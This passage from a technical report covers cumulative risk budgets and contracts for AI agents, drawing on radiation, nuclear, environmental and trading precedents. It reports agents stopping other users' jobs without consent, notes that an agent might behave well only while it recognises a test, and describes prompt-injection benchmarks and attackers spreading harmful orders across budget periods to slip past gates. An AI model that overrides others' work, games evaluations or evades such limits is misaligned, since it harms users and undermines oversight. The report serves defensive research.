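The square-root saving doesn't carry over to the chance of harm, because harm doesn't cancel out the way evidence can. An earlier offer can be evidence against the hospital appointment and a later one evidence for it, but a harmless action doesn't restore a deleted record. For 10,000 independent actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, replacing the sum with the square-root term would suggest a total risk of about 0.05%, when the true risk is almost 1%.

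A similar saving does hold for amounts that can come out above or below expectation. Suppose each of 10,000 purchases has an expected loss of at most €1 given everything that came before, and the actual loss is never more than €50 from what was expected. By the same kind of random-walk argument, the total loss is at most 10,000 + 50 × 526, or about €36,300, except with probability 10⁻⁶. If the deviations did not cancel, the worst case would be €510,000. The lower figure depends heavily on the €1 limit holding for every purchase, whatever the earlier losses were. If a supplier is secretly failing, the first few losses make later ones more likely, and the limit no longer holds.

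Privacy loss also has an agreed unit, but actions can cause different kinds of harm, such as losing money, leaking data or stopping a service. A single total can hide the harm that matters most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports a test on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read. A guard had to keep violations across all the fields of the agent's tool calls below 10%. It kept them to 2.9% but allowed every attack on the targeted fields, because harmless fields lowered the average. Giving each kind of field its own limit stopped all of those attacks. The company could likewise keep separate budgets for money, data and downtime, and require every action to fit within all of them.

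### Dividing a budget among steps

A designer who knows the steps in advance can give each one a share of the risk budget. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied security agents that classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. Each stage produces a set of possible labels that should include the right one. If three stages share a 10% risk of error equally, each gets 3.3%. The sets must then be so large that the agent refers more cases to people than necessary.

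If the same cases cause errors at several stages, the designer can recover some of the budget by subtracting the overlap, but subtracting too much understates the risk. Suppose three stages all fail on the same 10% of cases. The failure rates add up to 30%, and so do the overlaps between the three pairs of stages. Subtracting all three overlaps gives a risk of zero, when the true risk is 10%. Li proves that the subtraction is safe if the overlaps used link the stages without forming a loop. Here that allows two overlaps, giving the correct 30% − 20% = 10%. In Li's tests with two stages, a large enough audit of both together tightened the bound by 13.7%, while combining their separate certificates with a limit on their overlap tightened it by only 0.6%.

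Equal shares can also waste budget on steps that don't need it. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, search for the best way to divide the budget among agents that work in sequence. They measure a sequence by its worst single loss, such as how close a drone comes to an obstacle. This measure would miss the total of the company's 41 payments, since none is larger than €500.

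*What Can Be Enforced?* divides the allowed risk equally among the actions in a sequence. When there are many actions, each one's share becomes too small to verify. For example, a total allowed risk of 1% over 1,000 actions leaves 0.001% for each. A gate that sets its threshold from a sample of past violations needs about 100,000 of them to support that rate by standard methods. With fewer, it can meet the target only by blocking everything.

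Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a shared risk budget instead of fixed shares. Before each step, their system samples several possible outcomes and scores them using rules and a language model. It averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the very worst, and checks whether the result fits within the remaining budget. With an agent running Llama 3 70B, the success rate fell from 87.75% to 43.5% for attacks in the user's prompt and from 45.5% to 13.95% for attacks hidden in other material. The agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks. But the scores are estimates, so an attack whose risk is underestimated can still pass.

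### One budget for many agents

Agents that draw on the same resource need a shared risk budget. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that could tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert prompted them all to try to buy at once. When gates checked each order separately, they approved every order, and losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the limit.

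A shared ledger kept losses within the limit in all 300 simulated runs. Before each order went out, the ledger reserved 52% of the order's value against the limit, because the unrecoverable part would exceed that share only 5% of the time. A system that halted the agents only after losses appeared let losses reach 2.2 times the limit when its information arrived late.

The ledger's reliability depended on the accuracy of its charges. When the charges were half what they should have been, 32% of runs went over the limit. In another test, the alert also reduced the average share the company could recover from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the ledger still showed the company within its budget. Such shared causes seem realistic, because in recorded AgentDojo runs, a single planted instruction led to the same external action in 84% of runs on average, although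 the agents were working on different tasks.

Percentile charges can understate combined risk even when losses have no shared cause. Suppose two independent contracts each have a 4% chance of losing €10,000. Each loses money less than 5% of the time, so its 95th-percentile loss is zero and the ledger shows no charge for it. But the chance that at least one loses money is 7.84%, above the 5% cutoff. Mohammadi points out that *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, doesn't have this flaw. With that measure, the charge would be €8,000 for each contract.

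### What renewal does to the guarantee

Lahjouji and Colaco report that most deployed privacy systems fix a budget in advance and give the most accurate answer that budget permits. A budget may cover only a short period. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) gives the example of "user-day" privacy, which protects everything one user does in one day. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) converts the budgets of deployed systems to this unit where possible, to make them comparable.

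If a system allows ε = 1 per user per day and renews the budget each morning, the guarantee for any single day stays the same. But for a habit that shows up every day, such as visits to a clinic, the total ε after a year is 365 by basic composition. Even a sharper version of advanced composition gives about 270, which is far too high to protect anyone. Several systems may also hold data about the same person, but *DPolicy* (2025) notes that most public documentation covers one deployment at a time and omits the combined loss.

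The same problem affects certificates that expire. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) analyses AI systems that must pass a new audit each time they return to use. If each audit has a 5% chance of passing a system whose failure rate is right at the unacceptable level, such a system has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 audits. Halving the allowed error at each audit, starting from 2.5%, keeps the total below 5% however many audits there are. But under this schedule, if each audit uses 500 cases and must show a failure rate below 1%, even a system with no failures cannot pass the third audit.

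A compromise called α-investing adds to the error budget whenever a system passes. Audits can then continue indefinitely, but the method roughly limits the share of approved systems that are bad, not the chance that at least one is bad. deVadoss also warns that a firm could split one deployment into many to get a new budget for each, and suggests one budget for the whole firm.

In Mohammadi's simulation, an attacker who spread a series of harmful orders over three budget periods got 72% of them through. A gate could enforce both a daily limit, to restrict bursts, and a yearly limit, to restrict slow campaigns.

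Renewing a risk budget makes sense when the thing being used up also recovers. New income can justify a new payments budget each month. But a deleted backup stays deleted, and a colleague still knows what the assistant's offers revealed, so budgets for those losses should cover the whole life of the system.

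## Cumulative limits in radiation, nuclear, environmental and financial regulation

US radiation rules give each worker a dose limit that resets every year, although the risk from the dose lasts a lifetime. eCFR's *Occupational Dose Limits*, the government's online text of the rules as of July 2026, sets the limit for an adult at 5 rem a year. The rem is a unit of dose that weights each kind of radiation and each organ by the likely harm. The employer keeps track of each worker's total dose for the year. It must monitor anyone likely to receive more than a tenth of the limit and find out what dose a new worker has already received elsewhere that year, so a worker who changes plants does not get a new allowance.

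The dose counted toward the limit resets each year, but the added cancer risk accumulates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes these rules, uses a fatal cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem. A worker who received the full 5 rem every year for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem and an added risk of about 10% without ever exceeding the annual limit. Actual doses are generally far lower.

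Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body that advises regulators, recommended an average of 2 rem a year over five years, with no more than 5 in any one year. Under that rule, someone who receives 5 rem in each of the first two years has used the five-year allowance and can receive nothing for the next three. The 40-year maximum falls to 80 rem. The NRC declined to adopt the recommendation in 1991, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work on a lower limit.

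US rules do contain one lifetime limit. For unusual jobs, an employer may plan a "special exposure" on top of the ordinary limit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) caps a worker's lifetime total from these exposures at five times the annual limit, or 25 rem. The employer must record the dose and report it to the worker in writing within 30 days. But special and ordinary doses are counted separately, so a special exposure does not reduce what the worker may receive under the ordinary limit afterwards.

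### Whether small doses add up

Adding doses together makes sense if risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, which radiation scientists call the linear no-threshold model. A risk budget that subtracts a fixed amount for every action relies on the same assumption. If the body fully repaired the damage from small doses, a hundred of them could be harmless and the total would overstate the danger.

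Cancer counts cannot test the linear no-threshold model at low doses. About 20% of Americans already die of solid cancers, and the model predicts that 1 rem adds 0.05 percentage points. A study would need roughly 10 million people in each of two otherwise identical groups to detect that difference reliably. Regulators therefore extrapolate from higher doses, such as those received by atomic bomb survivors. The NRC accepts that cell repair complicates the relationship between dose and risk, but it found no alternative model with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that the threshold below which radiation causes no cancer, if there is one, would be no higher than 1 rem.

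If every dose carries some risk, staying under the limit isn't enough. For about 50 years US rules have also required employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove this requirement. The annual limits would stay, and employers would take precautions as doses passed set levels, such as training above 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem. A new procedure would let workers exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed below a cap.

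The NRC objects that ALARA has no stopping point. Plants differ widely in what they spend to avoid a given dose, and inspectors can enforce ALARA inconsistently. The planned guidance would value each rem that one person avoids at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. An employer could then refuse to spend more than $10,400 on a shield that spared 20 workers 0.1 rem each.

Critics find this inconsistent. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC reaffirmed the science behind the linear model while discarding the duty based on it. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, raises the concern that doses could rise towards the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replied that the change only removes ambiguity. But in 2021 the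 NRC rejected petitions against ALARA, saying that the duty required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. The critics seem right that a limit alone is poorly suited to a risk that rises in proportion to dose. A price per rem partly answers their objection if employers have to apply it, because it gives them a reason to prevent even doses below the limit.

The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC took comments on its proposal until 31 August (Greenberg Traurig, *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA From Radiation Protection Rules*, 2026). On 27 August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the change as still in preparation. The American Institute of Physics reported that final rules were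 due in November.

A gate that enforces only a budget has the same gap. The company's agent could stay within its €20,000 limit while spending €19,900 on work a careful buyer would have got for €8,000. A duty like ALARA would require it to compare plans and pick the cheaper one unless there was a reason not to.

### Small changes to a nuclear plant

The NRC also has to approve changes to reactors one at a time. An owner may want to test a pump less often or keep a valve out of service for longer, and each change slightly raises the chance of an accident. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, measures this increase in terms of core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the reactor's core.

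| Increase from one change, per reactor per year | What the NRC will normally do |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Consider it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Consider it if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Refuse to consider it |

Twenty changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all fall in the first row, but together they add 18 in a million, more than the NRC would normally consider in a single request. The guide therefore calls for tracking the cumulative effect of changes in the first two rows.

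The owner tracks the plant's total risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines estimated failure rates for equipment and operators. The total does not reset on a fixed date. An owner can offset an increase by improving safety elsewhere in the plant, and the guide allows owners to combine several changes in one package for this purpose. The total also changes whenever engineers revise the model, sometimes by more than the effect of the plant change under review.

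This dependence on the model had serious consequences at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff applied the guide's principles and let the owner postpone an inspection of the reactor vessel's lid by about six weeks. When workers inspected the lid in early 2002, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through its thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The estimate of added risk had not included corrosion on that scale, so keeping a running total of small increases would have missed the largest risk.

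### Assessing projects together

Environmental law often requires officials to consider a total without capping it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US agencies must study a project's effects before they approve it. Regulations from 1978 required them to consider those effects together with the effects of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible, because harm can come from actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant". The regulations set no common unit for measuring the total and no limit on it. Each agency wrote its own account for each project and could still approve the project after describing the combined damage.

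Most of that framework ended in 2025. In February the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued a rule withdrawing its regulations under the Act, including the definition of cumulative effects, effective in April. In May the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that the agency approving an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah did not have to study the separate drilling and refining projects that the railway might encourage. Agencies must still examine a project's own reasonably foreseeable effects, but no government-wide rule now requires them to add the effects of other parties' actions.

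European law required an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects and let each country set thresholds. Ireland based its threshold for peat extraction on size alone, requiring an assessment only for projects of 50 hectares or more. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for ignoring the cumulative effect of smaller projects. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, even though small-scale extraction had become mechanised and was steadily destroying valuable bogs. Like the company's €500 rule, the threshold allowed the harm to accumulate without any project having to evade it.

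Pollution budgets do set a limit. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency capped the nitrogen entering Chesapeake Bay at 185.9 million pounds a year and divided that amount among six states and the District of Columbia. Renewing the allowance each year is partly justified because the bay gradually flushes nitrogen out. But much of the nitrogen washes off farmland, and officials have to estimate that runoff with a model. The states also missed their 2025 deadline for putting in place the measures needed to meet the cap.

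### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital built up positions in 45 minutes that eventually cost it more than $460 million, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

Knight's router took each customer's order, called the parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. An old part of the software had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when the parent was full. Knight stopped using that code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not retest the old code. In July 2012, a technician installing an update missed one of eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, a setting intended for the update activated the old code on that server, and the old code no longer had a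 working counter.

The server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. The average trade was for about 100 shares, an ordinary size. Knight ended up with long positions of $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of $3.15 billion in others.

Knight had a check that kept the prices of individual orders within 9.5% of the market, but it did not cover these orders. Even if it had, a price check could not have limited the number of orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not send this information to the router.

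Knight had a suitable limit, a $2 million ceiling on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to the program that sent the orders. If the positions had built up evenly, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff watched the total grow on a monitoring screen that displayed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code there too.

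### What the market access rule requires

The rule that Knight broke had been in force for about a year. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset aggregate credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that look like duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged singly or over a short period. It must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

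The broker sets a monetary limit and keeps the running total. The rule doesn't specify when the total resets, but it requires an aggregate check before each order goes out. Knight lacked that check. Its limits for some trading groups also left out outstanding orders, which is the same mistake as counting *paid* but not *pending*.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

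Other brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2026 summary of inspection findings by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that rely on several stand-alone controls without considering them together. Some do not ensure that limits return to normal after a temporary increase. This is easy to overlook in a gate. If a manager raises the agent's budget for one busy week and nobody lowers it again, every later certificate will be valid for the temporary budget instead of the normal one.

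### Splitting cash deposits

A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add up same-day transactions that they know one person is behind. Someone with $45,000 could deposit $9,000 on each of five days and avoid a report. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even when the money is legal.

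The offence depends on the depositor's purpose, which can't be determined from the amounts alone. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 in takings each day leaves the same record as someone avoiding a report. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of investigations in which the tax authority had seized money on suspicion that someone was splitting deposits. The money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten of them. By then the tax authority had stopped pursuing such cases unless it suspected an illegal source.

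A gate that enforces a spending limit can add up the payments over the whole budget period, so it doesn't need to determine whether the agent split an invoice deliberately. Purpose is hard to ignore when the total is harmless and only the reason for splitting is suspicious, as sometimes happens when people divide up requests to an AI model.

### A cumulative threshold in AI law

In all these precedents, the total applies to something that persists, such as a worker, a reactor or a brokerage. A total for each AI agent would work poorly because the agent's operator can start another copy. A single budget for the whole firm, which deVadoss suggested for audits, is closer to how the market access rule works.

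The European Union's AI Act sets a cumulative threshold for computation, not for actions. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) in total. The developer tracks this total. A model that passes the threshold can still be used, but its developer has extra duties, such as technical documentation.

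Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that training computation is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, because much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation it does while working. Regulators would also find this computation hard to count, since agents can store the results, share them with each other or use them for further training.

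### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami proposes regulating how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human. Developers would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent can take, a maximum number of consecutive autonomous actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions before it must consult a person, once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk. The count could leave out steps with no outside effect, such as the agent's internal reasoning.

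A cumulative limit on actions can be set without describing the state of the world or naming the harm in advance. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, whose causes nobody can list. He regards impact measures and similar methods as impractical here because they need an observable state, whereas an agent's actions are easy to record. The payroll connections are a small example of a harm that nobody had named. A compulsory stop would show a person all the new connections at once, though it would not identify the problem.

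The inference from *T* − 1 to *T* is the weakest part. Suppose the company has shown that any sequence of 40 payments starting from a full budget is harmless. The rule would then permit 41, and the 41st would exceed the budget. Evidence about shorter sequences helps only if risk rises gradually with length, but several of the harms in this report appear at a particular step.

The evidence would also be hard to collect. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion sequences of length ten, so a developer could test only a tiny sample. Osogami's own safety evidence would also face two problems he warns about: testing for catastrophic risks in the real world is dangerous, and an agent may recognise an artificial test and behave well until it is over.

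The number of actions also depends on how an action is defined. Knight's router made 4 million trades while handling 212 parent orders, so either number could be the count. A developer could likewise define "run this script" as a single action, even if the script makes a thousand payments. Osogami expects developers to define actions so that their agents can do useful work, but that gives them a reason to define actions broadly. A regulator would have to set the unit, as the NRC does with the rem, or at least count every effect that leaves the system.

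Human review resets the count, and Osogami asks for careful supervision when an agent continues past its limit. As with the daily batches of payments, the reviewer would need to see the running total as well as the latest actions.

For agents that work together, Osogami would count the actions of the whole group, using a graph of which agents used each other's results. He has no solution for agents whose effects combine by chance. In the simulation, 50 purchasing agents each independently placed an order in response to one price alert, and even a limit of one action per agent would have let all 50 orders through.

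## Assume-guarantee reasoning: combining separately verified parts

A gate that limits each of 50 purchasing agents to one order still lets all 50 orders through, because it checks each agent without considering the other 49. Engineers who build systems from separately verified parts give each part a *contract*, a pair (*A*, *G*) where *A* is what the part assumes about its surroundings and *G* is what it guarantees if *A* holds.

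*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) counts a component as correct if its assumption *A* implies its guarantee *G*. A component whose assumption is false therefore meets its contract whatever it does. Someone has to check that the other components make the assumption true.

### The basic rule

Suppose the company's agent and its bookkeeper pay bills from the same account, and together they may spend €20,000. The agent's gate stops it at €15,000, on the assumption that the bookkeeper pays at most €5,000. The bank enforces that limit on the bookkeeper's card, so the total stays within €20,000 and nobody has to study the agent and the bookkeeper together.

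Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩ for "*M* ensures *P* in any surroundings that satisfy *A*", and *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ for two components running together. The rule is:

if ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩

Here *M*₁ is the agent, *M*₂ the bookkeeper, *A* the €5,000 limit and *P* the €20,000 limit. The rule works because the bookkeeper's part of any joint run satisfies *A*, and the agent ensures *P* in any surroundings that satisfy *A*, so no joint run can break *P*. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the rule for programs that exchange messages. It also proves the converse, that a suitable *A* exists whenever two components together satisfy *P*, because *A* can be a full description of *M*₂. The method saves work only if a much simpler *A* is enough, as it is here.

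If the company replaces its agent, it has to recheck only the agent's half. Narter and colleagues use an emergency-braking system to show how combining parts can remove assumptions. The vehicle's contract assumes that a safety supervisor will keep commanding the vehicle to move again after stops. The supervisor guarantees this, so the combined system's contract doesn't need to assume it. Assumptions about traffic remain because neither component controls the traffic.

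The rule covers trace properties. It does not rescue noninterference, which McLean's two connected components violate although each satisfies it alone.

### Two withdrawals from one balance

Programs that share data can interfere with each other between any two steps. In 1983 the computer scientist Cliff Jones proposed describing this interference explicitly. Besides the usual conditions on its start and end, each program gets a *rely condition*, which lists the changes that others may make while it runs, and a *guarantee condition*, which lists the changes it may make itself. Two programs can safely run side by side if:

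1. Every change that one program's guarantee permits is a change that the other's rely condition allows.
2. Every fact that a program checks and later uses stays true under all the changes its rely condition allows.

Suppose two agents share an account that holds €100, and each wants to withdraw €80:

| Step | Action | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 checks that 80 ≤ 100 | €100 |
| 2 | Agent 2 checks that 80 ≤ 100 | €100 |
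| 3 | Agent 1 withdraws €80 | €20 |
| 4 | Agent 2 withdraws €80 | −€60 |

Both checks were correct. Each agent assumed that nobody else would lower the balance between its check and its withdrawal, and for agent 2 that assumption was false. The first condition fails because each agent guaranteed only that it would check before withdrawing, which still allows it to withdraw between the other agent's check and withdrawal.

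A *lock* fixes this by allowing only the agent that holds it to check the balance and withdraw. The agent releases the lock afterwards. Each agent guarantees to lower the balance only while it holds the lock, and relies on no other agent lowering it during that time. Agent 2 has to wait, then reads €20, and its check fails.

A *reservation* does the same job with less waiting. The gate compares the request with the unreserved balance and sets the €80 aside in one indivisible step. Agent 2 then sees €20 available, so it cannot withdraw €80, but it can pay a €15 bill while agent 1 waits for the bank.

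If a lock expires after a minute, an agent that freezes for two minutes may then withdraw based on its old check, after someone else has spent the money. The account therefore has to reject withdrawals made under an expired lock. Neither locks nor reservations help if the bookkeeper can withdraw without using them.

Sometimes the programs' own rules prevent interference. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. One process subtracts *b* from *a* when *a* is larger, and the other subtracts *a* from *b* when *b* is larger. Starting from 12 and 18, they reach 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. Each process can safely work from a private copy of the other's number, because only the process with the larger number can act, so the other's number can't change in the meantime. The two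 withdrawing agents have no such rule, so a balance of €100 permits both to act.

### When each part depends on the other

The basic rule requires *M*₂ to satisfy *A* without help from *M*₁. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) points out that this rule does not support circular reasoning. But agents often depend on each other, with each behaving well provided the other does.

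Abadi and Lamport use two tiny processes to show when such circular reasoning is sound. One owns a variable *c* and repeatedly copies *d* into it. The other owns *d* and repeatedly copies *c* into it. Both variables start at 0.

The first process keeps *c* at 0 as long as *d* is 0, and the second keeps *d* at 0 as long as *c* is 0. Both therefore stay at 0 forever, because whichever process broke its guarantee first would have to do so while its assumption still held.

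This argument requires that if a process's assumption holds through step *n*, its guarantee holds through step *n* + 1. Without the extra step, both variables could change to 1 at the same instant without either process violating its specification, because each assumption would fail exactly when the guarantees did. The extra step rules this out and allows a proof by induction, as for an invariant. The requirement is reasonable because a component can react only to what has already happened.

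Abadi and Lamport credit the first theorem of this strength to Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), which covers processes that communicate only through messages.

The same reasoning fails for liveness. The first process also ensures that *c* eventually becomes 1 if *d* eventually does, and the second ensures the reverse. Yet both guarantees hold if both variables stay at 0. Neither process is the first to break its guarantee, because a failure to act "eventually" doesn't happen at any particular moment. Similarly, if a purchasing agent orders only after a finance agent approves, and the finance agent approves only after seeing the order, both can meet their contracts while nothing gets bought.

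One remedy is to arrange the promises so that they don't form a circle. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits Stark with a rule of this kind, and McMillan with a rule that does allow circular liveness arguments. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses arguments like those that show a program terminates, for example by finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever.

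Adding a deadline also works. "*c* is 1 by noon" is a safety property, because any violation happens at noon. But the deadline makes the contract harder to meet. A process that only copies its neighbour would break it, because it must meet its own guarantee at noon, before it can detect whether the neighbour has failed.

### Checkers that fail together

A contract for a language-model agent usually holds only with some probability, and combining these probabilities requires an assumption about how failures are correlated. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1% of faults. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. Their separate error rates don't determine which case applies.

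Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. One agent handed its work to another, and fixed code, not a language model, decided whether each had met its contract. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, a small open-weight model. The second ran one of three models, for 6,000 tasks each:

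| Second agent | At least one failed | Both failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,418 | 2,177 | 90% |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 3,112 | 2,289 | 74% |
| Different vendor's model | 2,501 | 1,987 | 79% |

When both agents ran the same model, they failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. They both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this association, but choosing that model from a different vendor had no consistent further effect.

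Part of the overlap could come from the handoff, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. In a smaller test where agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, two copies of one model still overlapped in about 83% of failures, compared with about 62% to 64% for different models. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from tasks that are hard for any of these models, and some of the rest from using the same model twice.

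The exact percentages probably won't carry over to stronger systems. The three researchers work independently, they wrote both the contracts and the scoring code, and a model that fails nearly 40% of the time doesn't represent leading models well. When they used Grok 4.5 as the first agent, it failed on only 1.7% of tasks and the overlap fell to 29%. The agents still failed together 33 times in 1,901 tasks, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent. The experiment also doesn't directly measure how many faults a second checker would catch, because the agents were doing tasks rather than checking each other's work.

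Correlation can help in a chain where both agents must succeed. Multiplying the two copies' success rates predicts that both will succeed on 38% of tasks, but they both succeeded on 60%. Correlation is dangerous in backup and review, where the company pays for a second agent because it expects that agent to succeed when the first fails.

An operator who doesn't assume independence and has no data on joint results may have no guarantee of overall success. Four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could each fail on a different quarter of the tasks, so that all four never succeed together. Bhardwaj and colleagues record how often groups of agents succeed on the same task, then compute the lowest overall success rate consistent with those records. For four agents on 717 tasks, data on pairs gave a guaranteed minimum of 24.6%. Adding data on groups of three raised it to 41.2%, while the observed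 rate was 53.3%. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator upgrades a model or gives the agents a different mix of tasks.

### Contracts for language-model agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a gate whose contracts express both assumptions and guarantees as temporal formulas. The assumptions cover what the agent doesn't control, including tool results, user input, permissions and other agents' actions. The guarantees cover the agent's own calls. A refund contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount.

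Separating assumptions from guarantees helps with diagnosis. If a customer gets too much money, ContrAgent reports whether the agent exceeded the limit or the policy service supplied a bad limit. It also checks for contracts that can't all be satisfied together.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service procedures in seven fields, with an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
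|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The gate blocks nearly as much as a very cautious judge but still lets the agent do its work. When the agent ran on a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%.

However, when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, the contracts caught only about 75% of them. They traced the misses to violations that no contract covered. Reading the agent's calls more accurately would have raised that share by 0.3 percentage points.

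ContrAgent supervises one agent at a time, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining several agents' contracts to future work. Two agents with separate copies of the gate could still make the two €80 withdrawals.

### Separate agents, shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents, in which each person had their own agent and all the agents drew on one resource, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The comparison used up to five recent models and 77 scenarios. None of the agents had formal contracts.

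In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

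The stale check behind the double withdrawal also occurred in another setting, where personal assistants filled a shared food order or booking and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but only 47% to 67% of runs had the message in that agent's context when it committed. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Agents honoured the request in 73% of failed Opus 5 cases rerun with this block, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun unchanged.

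Messages alone are not a reliable remedy. In a simulated clinic with shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did worse with direct messages than without them. Clear instructions helped more. An Opus 5 team succeeded in 95% of cases when told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator succeeded in 84% of cases but did not have those instructions, so the comparison shows that separate agents can do well, but not that teams are better.

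Identical agents pose a further difficulty because they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. They could complete eight jobs only if they split between the two. When all nine chose one service because of the same good news about it, the other sat idle. A reservation system would have shown the later agents that the popular service was full.

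### Interactions nobody listed

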